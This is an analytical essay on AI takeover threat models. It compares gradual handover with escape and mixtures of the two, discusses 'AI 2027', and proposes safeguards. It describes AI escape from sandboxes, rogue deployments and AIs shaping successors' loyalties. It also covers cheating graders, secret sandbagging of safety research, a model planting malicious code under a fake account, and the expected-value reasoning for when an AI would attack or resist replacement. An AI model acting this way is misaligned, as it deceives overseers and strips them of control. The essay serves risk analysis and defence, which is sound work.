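This answer explains why one owner can't fix the problem, but it is less convincing about governments. A state with obedient AIs could ask them to predict the shortages, design a tax and enforce it. It would also have plenty to tax in an economy ten times as large. The scenario ends in mass death only if governments are unwilling to feed people, as well as under pressure from companies. That is possible, since governments have let people starve before, but it is an additional assumption. The scenario could also end with a small group of owners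 keeping control while everyone else loses it, which would be terrible, but some humans would still be in control.

The invented example gave a 2% chance of catastrophe when goals are not misaligned, all of it from a shared fault in the food supply. Kulveit and colleagues' argument justifies raising that to, say, 4%. A larger increase would be justified if they had shown why rich governments would stop providing for people.

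### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe is different again, because it doesn't require AIs to gain any authority. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as a "perfect storm" of manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Together, these leave society too weak to survive a shock.

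For example, a cyberattack might cut off a country's power for two weeks. If people trust official announcements, they ration food and wait. But after years of convincing fake announcements, they may ignore the real ones, and hoarding and violence could kill more people than the blackout.

The damage could accumulate while human managers still run every company, so how much authority AIs hold is a poor warning sign. But a handover would make the shock more dangerous, because the AIs running essential services may share the same weaknesses.

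### Would people let it happen?

In a paper published in August 2026, Jedlička argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues are unlikely to happen as described because they neglect how societies respond. Both include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows things down, and both treat people mostly as onlookers.

Jedlička proposes several mechanisms that could change the course of events:

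- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise change policy before AI has done much damage.
- **Organised resistance.** English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The people who now fear for their jobs are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.
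- **Differences between countries.** The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies in China. AI would therefore spread at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.
- **Early decisions.** Britain settled a conflict over the width of railway tracks with a law in 1846, and such choices are hard to undo. Early rules for AI could also last a long time.
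- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people will grow fond of AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AIs restrict their freedom and fight back. Two hostile political camps could form.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a reaction to an expected breakthrough that becomes strong enough to redirect AI development. This reaction could happen before the breakthrough and even prevent it.

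The criticism is fair. A handover scenario in which nobody strikes, sues or votes for an anti-AI party leaves out something that already happens. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* tells people who judge such stories to "play the video forward" from the present world without adding convenient miracles, and resistance to AI easily meets that standard.

But the examples don't show that resistance works. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had more power because studios needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage, since a strike doesn't hurt an employer who no longer needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early on, but fewer people have a reason to join it then.

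Kulveit and colleagues also anticipated the objection that people would notice and coordinate. They reply that economic power would already be shaping the politics and culture through which people would have to act. Christiano argues that countries that slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. Neither reply shows that a cautious country as large as the European Union would lose its independence. It might grow more slowly, keep its human-run ports and be the only place that could help when AI-run systems failed elsewhere.

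Jedlička's argument also doesn't fully support the conclusion that the gradual scenarios are unlikely. More branches make any exact sequence less probable, but several branches could still end in the same loss of influence. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power, perhaps permanently, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden upheaval. Even then, the upheaval might not help, because conflict is one of the shocks that Christiano expects to set off a collapse.

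In the invented example, society becomes too dependent on the AIs to remove them in 50% of cases where companies have put them in charge. Lowering this to 40% accounts for possible resistance without assuming that it usually succeeds.

### Would armed forces hand over control?

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states suppress a revolt, according to Jedlička. That depends on how much of the state's force AI controls, which is the subject of Steckler's essay of October 2026. Steckler, who once commanded a US military unit, describes three ways in which an AI could overcome armed forces:

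- It could take over their existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that the military had already handed to AI.
- It could build weapons of its own.
- It could threaten or persuade leaders into ordering their troops not to fight.

Existing weapons are hard to take over because people guard and operate them, and most have no internet connection. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. It also has thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. Steckler alone was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. Even with total control of the internet and the power grid, AI agents could have disabled virtually none of that equipment. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and narrow AI, and people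 have to launch them.

Armed forces also change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made mounted cavalry obsolete. The system that controls US nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019.

These facts are strong evidence against a takeover by force in the next few years, but weaker evidence against a handover that takes decades. The cavalry did give up its horses, and a 30-year delay starting now would end well before 2070, the deadline in the invented example. War may also shorten the delay. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the US Air Force's plans depend on AI, though getting its people comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

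Physical control of a weapon is also only part of controlling how it is used. A pilot may fly the aircraft while an AI chooses the target and supplies the reasons for attacking it. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

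Keating (2026) makes a related point about nuclear weapons in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. People who want a human to make the final decision usually have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American attack was false. Petrov could do this only because he was willing to doubt the machine, and an officer who has seen an AI be right a thousand times may not be willing to doubt it.

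Steckler grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable but argues that overcoming all of them is improbable. The obstacles within each of the three approaches do combine, but an AI would need only one approach to succeed. The number of tanks makes seizing the arsenal harder but has little bearing on whether an AI could persuade a president. The success of that approach depends more on whether 2 million people would obey an order to stand down that seemed to come from the proper authority.

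Even an army that stays entirely under human command might not be able to undo a handover. Soldiers could occupy the shipping company's offices and switch off its AI, but they couldn't then plan the voyages of several hundred ships. If *R* still exceeds *S*, the army's victory would lead to famine. Steckler's argument therefore makes a decisive strategic advantage much less likely, but a major strategic advantage only slightly less likely.

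Even so, human control of the armed forces remains valuable because it gives a government time. If the AIs can't defend themselves, people can remove them one port at a time while training replacements.

The invented figures can reflect this. The chance that AIs with misaligned goals turn on a dependent society and cause a catastrophe stays at 50%, so the chance of a handover catastrophe given misaligned goals is

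0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12

If AIs that cause such a catastrophe go on to control the planet in only 30% of cases, the chance of that outcome is 0.036. For the catastrophe alone, adding the cases without misaligned goals gives

0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.064

About 44% of that total comes from AIs that do what their owners want or fail by accident, which better alignment would not prevent.

### Handing over by choice

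All these accounts assume that people lose control without meaning to. In November 2026, a public argument began over whether some people in AI want to give up control. *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) traces the definition of "handoverism" to an October essay by the writer Scott Alexander, who distinguished it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. A handoverist puts human interests first but thinks that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve them best.

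Alexander described several forms this could take. In the most extreme, called "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who didn't prefer this outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists, and feared extinction more.

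According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of the view, and that it is more common among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is one person's impression, formed within weeks of moving to San Francisco, so it shows that the view is common in some circles but can't support a precise figure.

Critics object to the goal as well as the risk. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, is dismayed by a 2023 Anthropic slide that described a future "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval.

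Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that he or the company supports a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer such support from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public.

The companies' alternative is less clear. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs and to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz thinks every plan for avoiding a handover is at least as bad as the handover itself, except not building superintelligence. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" points to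 the same competitive pressure that drives the shipping companies. In roon's view, it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations that give more of themselves to AI have tended to succeed.

A handover by choice would skip most of the links in the table, because people would grant the AI political influence and control of force directly. Its safety would depend almost entirely on whether they could recognise an aligned AI. Suppose 30% of candidate AIs are misaligned, and a test passes 95% of aligned AIs and 20% of misaligned ones. The chance that an AI which passes is misaligned is

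(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.08

An 8% chance of permanently giving the world to a misaligned AI is already high. A misaligned superintelligence might pass the test every time, which would raise the chance to about 31%, the same as choosing without a test.

Public opinion is the main obstacle to a deliberate handover. Williams calls the idea extremely unpopular outside the communities where it is common. The reaction in November resembles the mechanism Jedlička describes, since people began to organise against an outcome that hadn't happened yet. But voters who would reject a godlike ruler in a referendum may still accept an AI scheduler at the local port, and nobody will ask them to vote on the combined effect of such decisions.

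## Scenarios in which handover and escape occur together

The escape and handover scenarios are two ends of a range. In a pure escape, an AI takes all its power quickly and against its developers' wishes, while in a pure handover people give it all its power slowly and willingly. In between, an AI might use a laboratory's computers with permission but for secret purposes, or break out and then support itself with income from customers. The pace can also change partway through. Sotala pointed out in 2016 that an AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power could still find a way to make itself far more powerful.

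### An AI that never leaves the company

In this mixture, an AI company trusts its AIs with research, and they improve themselves on the company's own machines.

| Step | Comes from | Easier or harder than in the original |
|---|---|---|
| The company lets AIs run its research | Handover | Easier, because the company knows this work best and gains most from automating it |
| Some AIs secretly use the company's computers for their own purposes | Escape, without the break-out | Easier, because they have no weights to steal and no servers to rent |
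| They train the next model to share their goals | Neither | Possible only because training models is their job |
| AI improves AI until it is superintelligent | Escape | Easier, because the company pays for the chips |
| Customers, governments and armies come to rely on the models | Handover | Easier, because these are the best models available |
| The AIs take control | Escape | Harder while the company can still cut the power, easier afterwards |

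Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Rob Wiblin on a podcast in 2025 that AI companies would probably automate themselves before most other firms. Their researchers are among the highest-paid knowledge workers in the world, and their leaders expect automated research to matter far more than anything a customer might do with the same chips. An AI company could therefore be run almost entirely by AI while the shipping company still has human managers, and someone watching the wider economy for signs of a handover would miss it.

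Greenblatt calls the second step a "rogue deployment", meaning AIs that run on the company's computers without its monitoring. It doesn't require the parts of an escape with the least evidence, such as copying the weights out and surviving a search. However, the owners can still switch the AIs off if they find out in time. In the invented example, the version with the explosion first had a probability of 0.135 given misaligned goals, which included a 0.9 chance of getting out. Removing that step raises the probability to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The increase is small because a superintelligence would probably have got out anyway.

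Cotra's account of a takeover closely matches this mixture. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes a possible further jump, like the one before July 2026, in how many agents cooperate, how far ahead they plan and how much they deceive. Such agents might try hard to keep a rogue deployment going. They could draw newer models into the group, try to make those models loyal to it, and weaken the company's security and monitoring. The newer models would extend the deployment, and the group could then come to run the company. Once governments and armies depended on the company's models, the group could seize power by force, a step Steckler doubts.

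Cotra's agents don't have to redesign themselves in secret, because the company keeps building better models anyway, but they need each new model to take their side. The agents in the July incident picked up material that earlier ones had left, but used it for more hacking and cheating, so the incident is weak evidence that loyalty to a long-term plan would carry over. Cotra also warns that those agents concentrated on fooling an automated scorer and could easily have hidden better from people, so a later group might give no clear warning.

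### From cheating to takeover

Greenblatt, who also worked on the investigation of the July incident, gave a fuller version in an August 2026 conversation with Patel. In this version, the AIs are not plotting at first. They do very well at the parts of AI research whose results are easy to check, but worse at subtler parts, such as foreseeing the risks of a new training method. Doing the checkable parts well is enough to keep progress going, so careless AIs build more capable AIs that are also careless, and people understand less and less of what is happening.

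The companies catch some of the AIs' cheating and train against it. This teaches some honesty, but it also rewards any cheating that people miss. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability *h* and then earns 1 point, while an honest failure earns nothing. A cheat earns 1 point if nobody notices and loses 1 point if somebody does. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating pays on average when

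1 − 2*d* > *h*

On an easy task, where *h* is 0.9, cheating is the better strategy only if the company catches fewer than 5% of cheats. On a hard task, where *h* is 0.1, it is the better strategy if the company catches fewer than 45%. This fits Greenblatt's experience that AIs cheat most on tasks at the limit of their ability, which are the tasks a company automating its research would give them.

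Later in the story, large teams of superhuman AIs are strongly driven to get high scores, and taking over becomes a reliable way to get them. An AI told to build a better model might find it easier to deceive the company about its results and then stop anyone from correcting it. It might also give the next model misaligned values because that helps with the task.

Patel objected that punished children usually learn values and rarely plot against their parents. Greenblatt replied that children have evolved social instincts and go through far less training than AI models do. Patel also cited Anthropic's audits, in which misaligned behaviour had become less common overall. Greenblatt counts this as good news, but expects the worst incidents to become rarer and more serious. He also suspects that models often recognise the audits as tests. These two points make the theory hard to disprove with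 audits alone. Checking how models behave on the hardest real tasks would be a better test, because the theory predicts the most cheating there.

Patel also objected that an AI obsessed with its score would cause corporate frauds and crashes, or break into OpenAI, change its score and stop, rather than take over. Greenblatt answered that companies would harden their systems and train against each such trick, which could leave AIs that plan further ahead. If taking over were easy enough, an AI might also do it just to keep its options open. Patel ended up more worried about cheating but still not convinced that a takeover was very likely. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040, by any route, at about 35–40%.

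The argument is weakest where it requires AIs from competing companies to cooperate. Greenblatt suggests that these AIs might share traits, citing the way Google's models kept lamenting their own failures. Google traced this habit to training data from earlier models, and it persisted even after staff removed every gloomy example. This is good evidence that a trait can pass from one company's older models to its newer ones, but it has little bearing on whether rival companies' models would cooperate. A scenario in which a few AIs begin a takeover by corrupting their own company's next model avoids this problem.

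Such AIs may not need to hide. Greenblatt worries that a company could ask its AI to retrain itself and get a refusal when no employee understands the work well enough to do it instead. AIs could also fail quietly. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### A long handover that ends in a sudden seizure

The shipping company's story can run unchanged for years and then end like an escape.

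1. People put AIs in charge of companies and public services, as in the handover scenario. This gets easier if the AIs are planning a seizure, because they have a reason to do excellent work.
2. People also give them factories, robots and weapons. This too comes from the handover scenario, but it is harder, because armies are slower to delegate than shipping companies.
3. The AIs hide their intentions, as in the escape scenario. This is much harder over years than over weeks.
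4. They seize control within hours or days. This last step of the escape scenario becomes easier, because they already hold most of what they need.

Greenblatt described two versions to Wiblin. In the one he found most plausible of all, people give the AIs everything they need. The AIs sabotage the research that would expose them but otherwise behave well and cure diseases. They turn on people only if people get in their way, which may never happen. They could leave life on Earth pleasant and do as they like with the rest of space.

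The other version is a "sudden robot coup", in which the United States and China each build a vast robot army because each fears the other, and the robots then seize power. An off switch for these robots is hard to design because it has to work by remote signal, and the robots must be unable to block the signal or tamper with the switch.

Secrecy is the main difficulty in both versions. If people have a 5% chance each year of discovering what the AIs intend, the chance that those intentions stay hidden for 15 years is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Discovery also has to come early enough to be useful, because by year 14 people might no longer be able to remove the AIs.

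This mixture also complicates the arithmetic because it belongs to both original scenarios. In the invented example, the probability given misaligned goals is now 0.15 for an explosion inside the laboratory that ends in catastrophe and 0.12 for a handover catastrophe. If half of the handover catastrophes also involve such an explosion, the overlap is 0.06 and the chance of at least one is 0.15 + 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.21. An analyst who added the mixture as a third alternative would count those cases more than once.

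### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known published scenario, combines an intelligence explosion inside a company with a long handover. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AIs take over its coding and then its research during 2027. One of them, Agent-4, is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings after staff find evidence that it has been deceiving them.

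In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins the government's trust, gains a fast-growing economy of robots and factories, and reaches a secret understanding with China's AI. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops relying on Agent-4 and builds AIs whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, and a small group of people controls a superintelligence.

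The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, and added the hopeful branch after finishing the other. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI as capable as the story describes, but their median dates were later.

Their expected timing has since shifted both later and earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the story's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues had used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was speeding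 up research as much as it does five months later in the story.

Progress can be behind the story on one measure and ahead on another because the first averages many predictions, while the second covers only how much AI speeds up research. Both measures concern the first half of the story. Agent-4's loyalty to its own goals, the government's trust and the attack remain untested, and the accuracy of the earlier dates is not a reason to think those steps more likely.

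### When would an AI turn against people?

In the race ending, the AIs wait for more than two years after becoming superintelligent. Shulman's inequality, which Sotala uses, helps to explain why. The AI acts if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 40. It acts instead of cooperating if it estimates its chance of success at more than 40%. If it expects people to replace it, and the value of cooperation falls to 10, it acts if that estimate is above 10%.

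Shulman (2010) concluded in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI that might beat humanity but can't be confident of it is less likely to win and also has less reason to try. This is partly reassuring, but much less so if the AI expects to be replaced, because it then has less to lose by trying.

Every term changes as the AI gains authority. P rises as the AI gains resources. Cooperation becomes more valuable because the AI already gets much of what it wants. Failure may become less bad for the AI, since people can't easily punish an AI that runs their ports. Success may also become more valuable, because an AI with its own robots and power stations loses less in a destructive attack. The table keeps the value of success at 100 for simplicity, and its other figures are invented.

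| The AI's position | P | Failure | Cooperation | Acts if P is above | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises the company | 0.02 | 0 | 40 | 0.40 | No |
| Advises, and expects replacement | 0.02 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | No |
| Runs the company and its ports | 0.30 | 10 | 70 | 0.67 | No |
| Runs them, and expects replacement | 0.30 | 10 | 20 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Runs most of the economy | 0.95 | 10 | 90 | 0.89 | Yes |

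With these figures, people can safely replace the adviser now, but replacing it a few years later sets off an attack. Companies replace their models regularly, so a routine upgrade could trigger one. But an AI that has trained its successor to share its goals loses little by being replaced and can keep waiting. A clash is then less likely early on and more likely later, when the AI is better prepared.

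The rule can apply even to an AI that cares about people. Sotala notes that an AI whose goals include human welfare might still attack first if it expected people to stop it from pursuing those goals. A weaker AI could also act without trying to conquer the world, by threatening limited harm to get more resources or by trying only to put itself beyond the reach of stronger rivals.

How much an AI would lose by attacking also depends on the type of attack. Guns can be aimed at chosen targets, whereas a pandemic endangers everyone, including the workers who keep the AI's power stations running. An AI that can attack selectively, or rebuild what it destroys, would lose less.

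The inequality compares acting now with cooperating, but an AI can also wait and act later. Suppose P is 0.5 today, so that an attack is worth 50 and the basic rule favours it over cooperation at 40. Suppose also that P will reach 0.9 in a year, and that people have a 20% chance of replacing the AI before then, an outcome worth 10. Waiting is worth

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74

The AI waits, but if the chance of replacement is 60%, waiting is worth only 42 and the AI attacks now. Greenblatt gave Wiblin similar reasons for an early attack: rival AIs, people getting better at controlling AI, and impatience.

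All of this assumes an AI that has stable goals, estimates its chances sensibly and chooses accordingly. An overconfident AI might attack with a 2% chance of success because it believed the chance was 50%. Greenblatt's cheating AIs may have urges that differ from one situation to another rather than a single set of goals. Sotala adds that an AI could be rational in some ways and irrational in others, and that ignoring threats can itself be a rational policy because it discourages people from making them. Irrationality can also prevent an attack that would have benefited the AI. The rule is therefore less useful for predicting when an AI will attack than for finding changes that make an attack more tempting.

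One such change can work in people's favour. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs inexpensive things they want as long as they behave safely. If this raised the value of cooperation to the AI from 40 to 70 in the first example, the AI would need a 70% chance of success before it acted.

### An escaped AI that works with willing people

An AI can also escape first and then gain resources by trade. The first step belongs to the escape scenario, and the second mostly to the handover scenario.

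| Step | Comes from | Easier or harder than in the original |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gets out and keeps a copy running | Escape | About the same |
| It does paid work and rents servers | Handover | Easier than stealing computing, but harder than running a company whose owners support it |
| Customers, employees or a government come to value it | Handover | Harder if they know that it escaped |
| Its allies protect it from removal | Both | Easier than hiding alone |
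| It takes control, or threatens to do harm | Escape | Easier with human helpers, but some of them may talk |

Suppose a copy costs $2,000 a month to run and earns $2,500. Every four copies then earn enough surplus to run a fifth, so the number of copies grows by 25% a month if there is enough work. One copy becomes about 15 in a year and about 210 in two years. If each copy earns only $1,900, the AI slowly runs out of money. The losses in the business experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that today's models would struggle to cover their costs, though they would probably do better at freelance programming than at running a café.

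Even the profitable version is slow: the AI's old company may have built far stronger models before the escaped one can afford 200 copies.

Some of the people willing to help an escaped AI might not know it is an AI, and others might know but not ask where it came from. Criminals might want its skills, and a government without a leading AI company might shelter it. In Sotala's analysis, allies make an attack by the AI more likely by protecting it from retaliation, but the risk of losing them makes an attack less likely. Greenblatt points out that an AI planning to kill most of humanity would need robots or loyal humans to keep its industry going.

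An AI that relies on people gives up an advantage, though. Greenblatt thinks AIs could run large conspiracies more easily than humans because they don't have to recruit anyone untrustworthy. He told Patel about an incident during a UK AI Security Institute test, in which a model, apparently Anthropic's Claude Mythos, offered a real software project a fix with malicious code hidden in it. The project's maintainer noticed and refused. The model then opened a second account and posed as another user who needed the fix, and the maintainer refused again. One careful person stopped the model, but an AI looking for business partners can try thousands of people and needs only a few to agree.

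An escaped AI that trades with people has reason to turn against them early. Anyone who identifies it may delete it, so cooperation is worth little to it, and its chances of success get worse as the laboratories improve. An attack by such an AI is more likely to be limited and desperate than to conquer the world, but it could still kill millions.

### Noticing that a case has changed

An assessor should recheck a case's classification whenever the AI gains something new. It helps to ask who agreed to the gain and who could still take it back.

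| Change | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| An ordinary handover becomes a takeover inside the company | AIs choose the training data and tests for their successors; nobody can account for some of the computing |
| A gradual handover approaches a sudden seizure | AIs gain control of weapons, or could keep their own power and repairs going without people; the company plans to replace them |
| A handover becomes an escape | Copies keep running after the owners withdraw permission |
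| An escape becomes a handover | Customers or officials who know what the AI is oppose its removal |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A company might find that approved jobs account for only 97% of the computing it used last month. The missing 3% could be waste, so the assessor should compare it with earlier months and trace where it went. If AIs keep the records of both approved jobs and total use, the records could match and still be wrong. The assessor then needs a figure that the AIs can't edit, such as a reading that a person takes from the building's electricity meter.

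## Choosing safeguards for each scenario

It matters which scenario a case belongs to, because a measure that stops one may do nothing about the other, or even make it more likely. An analyst can check this by taking a scenario one step at a time and answering five questions:

1. What could interrupt this step?
2. Who must act?
3. How much time do they have?
4. How would anyone notice that the measure had failed?
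5. What does the measure do to the other scenario?

The question about time has some simple arithmetic behind it. If people need *D* days to detect a problem, *C* days to choose a response and *A* days to carry it out, the measure works only if

*D* + *C* + *A* < *T*

where *T* is the time before the step becomes irreversible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were on the internet for eleven days before the company realised what was happening. If an escaped AI became impossible to remove after ten days, even an instant shutdown would come too late, and faster detection would be worth more than a faster shutdown. In a handover, *T* may be ten years, but a new law can use up several of them.

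The question about failure is easy to neglect because an alarm is silent both when nothing has happened and when it is broken. A laboratory can test the alarm by having its own staff try to smuggle out a harmless file.

### What each change is worth in the invented example

The invented example started with a 0.3 probability of misaligned goals. Given misaligned goals, the escape scenario had a probability of 0.05 and the handover scenario 0.10, for a total of 0.0435. Halving the escape scenario gives

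0.3 × (1 − 0.975 × 0.90) = 0.0368

The other changes work the same way.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0435 |
| Halve the escape scenario | 0.0368 |
| Remove the escape scenario | 0.0300 |
| Halve the handover scenario | 0.0293 |
| Halve the chance of misaligned goals | 0.0218 |
| Remove the escape scenario, but raise handover to 0.15 | 0.0450 |

In the last row, a perfect safeguard leaves the world worse off than no safeguard. This could happen if a board heard that no AI had ever escaped from a laboratory and concluded that AIs were safe to put in charge of companies. Laboratory containment does not restrain an AI that has contracts and a bank account. The rise to 0.15 is a guess, but a smaller rise could also matter. Removing escape stops being worthwhile once handover passes 0.145, and halving escape stops being worthwhile at about 0.123.

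The ranking also depends on disputed estimates. In the later figures, an intelligence explosion inside the laboratory that ends in catastrophe has a probability of 0.15, and a handover catastrophe has a probability of 0.12, with an overlap of 0.06. The total probability of catastrophe from misaligned goals is then 0.063. Removing the explosion would lower this to 0.036 and removing the handover would lower it to 0.045, so the explosion is now the better target. Halving the chance of misaligned goals would lower the total to 0.0315, a larger reduction than either.

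### Safeguards against escape

| Step | What could interrupt it | Who acts, and how fast | Sign of failure | Effect on handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gets out | Machines with no path to the internet; few permissions | The laboratory, before each test | Staff can get a test file out unnoticed | Harmful if it makes people trust AIs too much |
| It copies its weights | Storage that two people must unlock; limits on outgoing data | The laboratory, before training ends | Large transfers that nobody can explain | Little |
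| It goes unnoticed | Staff who may halt a run on suspicion | The team on duty, within hours | An outsider reports the problem first | Helpful if the team also watches AIs in use |
| It gets computing | Identity checks; searches for stolen capacity | Cloud companies and chip owners, within days | Machines are busy with work nobody ordered | Little |
| It becomes superintelligent | Limits on automated AI research | The laboratory or a regulator, within weeks | Models improve faster than staff can explain | Delays the AIs that companies might put in charge |
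| It takes control | Cutting networks and shutting down data centres | Governments, within hours or days | A drill causes shortages | Helpful, because backups make AI managers replaceable |

**Containment.** The July incident is strong evidence against partial isolation, because the agents got out again two days after OpenAI's repairs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems in August. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown whether the new controls would prevent another escape. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not break into a fully hardened target is more encouraging, though it covers only one model and one kind of target.

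Luuk tested a different kind of barrier in simulation by requiring a slow authorisation for ten of the 100 discoveries an agent could make. Without these authorisations, the superintelligence in the digital version finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary agent, but with them it finished only 2.8 times as fast. They add the same delay for both agents, but the superintelligence wastes so little time elsewhere that waiting takes up most of its total time.

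The simulated agents could not forge an approval or talk somebody into giving one. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the systems around them, so a delay enforced only by software might not have stopped them for long. For this reason, Luuk recommends building physical steps into digital systems. An AI can't speed up an approval that requires a technician to walk across a building and turn a key, though it could still deceive the technician.

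OpenAI's alarms raised an alert in June, but the staff who interpreted it let the tests continue. The most useful change may therefore be to let the person on duty stop a run without first proving that anything is wrong. This will waste computing on false alarms, but delay can do far more harm. If an AI escaped as a single copy and the number of copies doubled every day, there would be four to find after two days and 2,048 after eleven.

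**Denying computing power.** Hugging Face's checks for bots stopped some of the July agents from opening accounts. This is weak evidence that such checks would stop an escaped AI, because the agents weren't trying to rent servers to survive on, and a more determined AI could hire a person to sign up for it. Cutting off an escaped AI completely would require cloud companies in every country to take part, but partial refusal would still help. An AI that can get only a little computing power improves slowly, which gives defenders time even if they can't find it.

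**Emergency response.** *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls for comprehensive protocols before an incident, because failures in advanced AI could spread through essential services. China took an early step in February 2025, when its national emergency plan put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). The listing shows that officials take the danger seriously, but it does not show that they could remove an AI from thousands of machines.

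OpenAI's response in July succeeded, but slowly, even though none of the agents was fighting to stay in operation.

Shutting down data centres and networks could also kill people if hospitals and food suppliers depend on them. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that essential services can manage without AI for a few weeks. Preparing services for this also lowers the AI's estimate of its chance of success (*P* in Shulman's inequality), which may deter an attack.

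### Safeguards against handover

| Step | What could interrupt it | Who acts, and how fast | Sign of failure | Effect on escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers stop checking | Planted errors, with credit for catching them | Auditors, within months | Nobody catches the errors | Little |
| The board delegates | Spending caps; decisions reserved for people | The board, insurers or regulators, before the change | The caps rise every year | Helpful, because the AI has fewer tools for getting out |
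| Rivals follow | Liability; a rule for the whole industry | Lawmakers, within a few years | Companies with human managers close | Helpful if developers become more careful |
| Society becomes dependent | Trained staff, stocks and drills | Companies and governments, before the staff retire | Nobody dares to hold a drill | Helpful, because shutdowns do less damage |
| The AIs turn against people | A named official who can remove them; separate supplies | That official, within days | The order has no effect | Helpful in any emergency |

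**Limits on authority.** Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggest looking at three things that people can change without understanding a model's inner workings: its deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances (what it has the means to do) and its permissions (what people allow it to do with those means). At the shipping company, the context includes ports that a region depends on, one affordance is a link to the bank, and one permission is to spend up to a fixed sum. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the permissions its task requires, and warn that a very capable one might manipulate people into granting more.

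To be effective, a spending cap has to cover the total as well as each order. The AI shopkeeper in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom could spend up to $80 per order, but an AI that places 1,000 such orders a day can spend $80,000. Evidence that limits work comes mainly from small businesses like Anthropic's shop, where required procedures helped to end most of the losses. This is weak evidence that limits would stop an AI that is trying to get around them.

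One safeguard is **a person who can reverse the AI's decisions** in practice, not only on an organisation chart. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. They also need protection from blame, or they will defer to the AI. A company could make refusal normal by having the responsible manager take the AI out of service for one randomly chosen day every quarter.

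The practice has to start while the AI is still too weak to gain by resisting removal.

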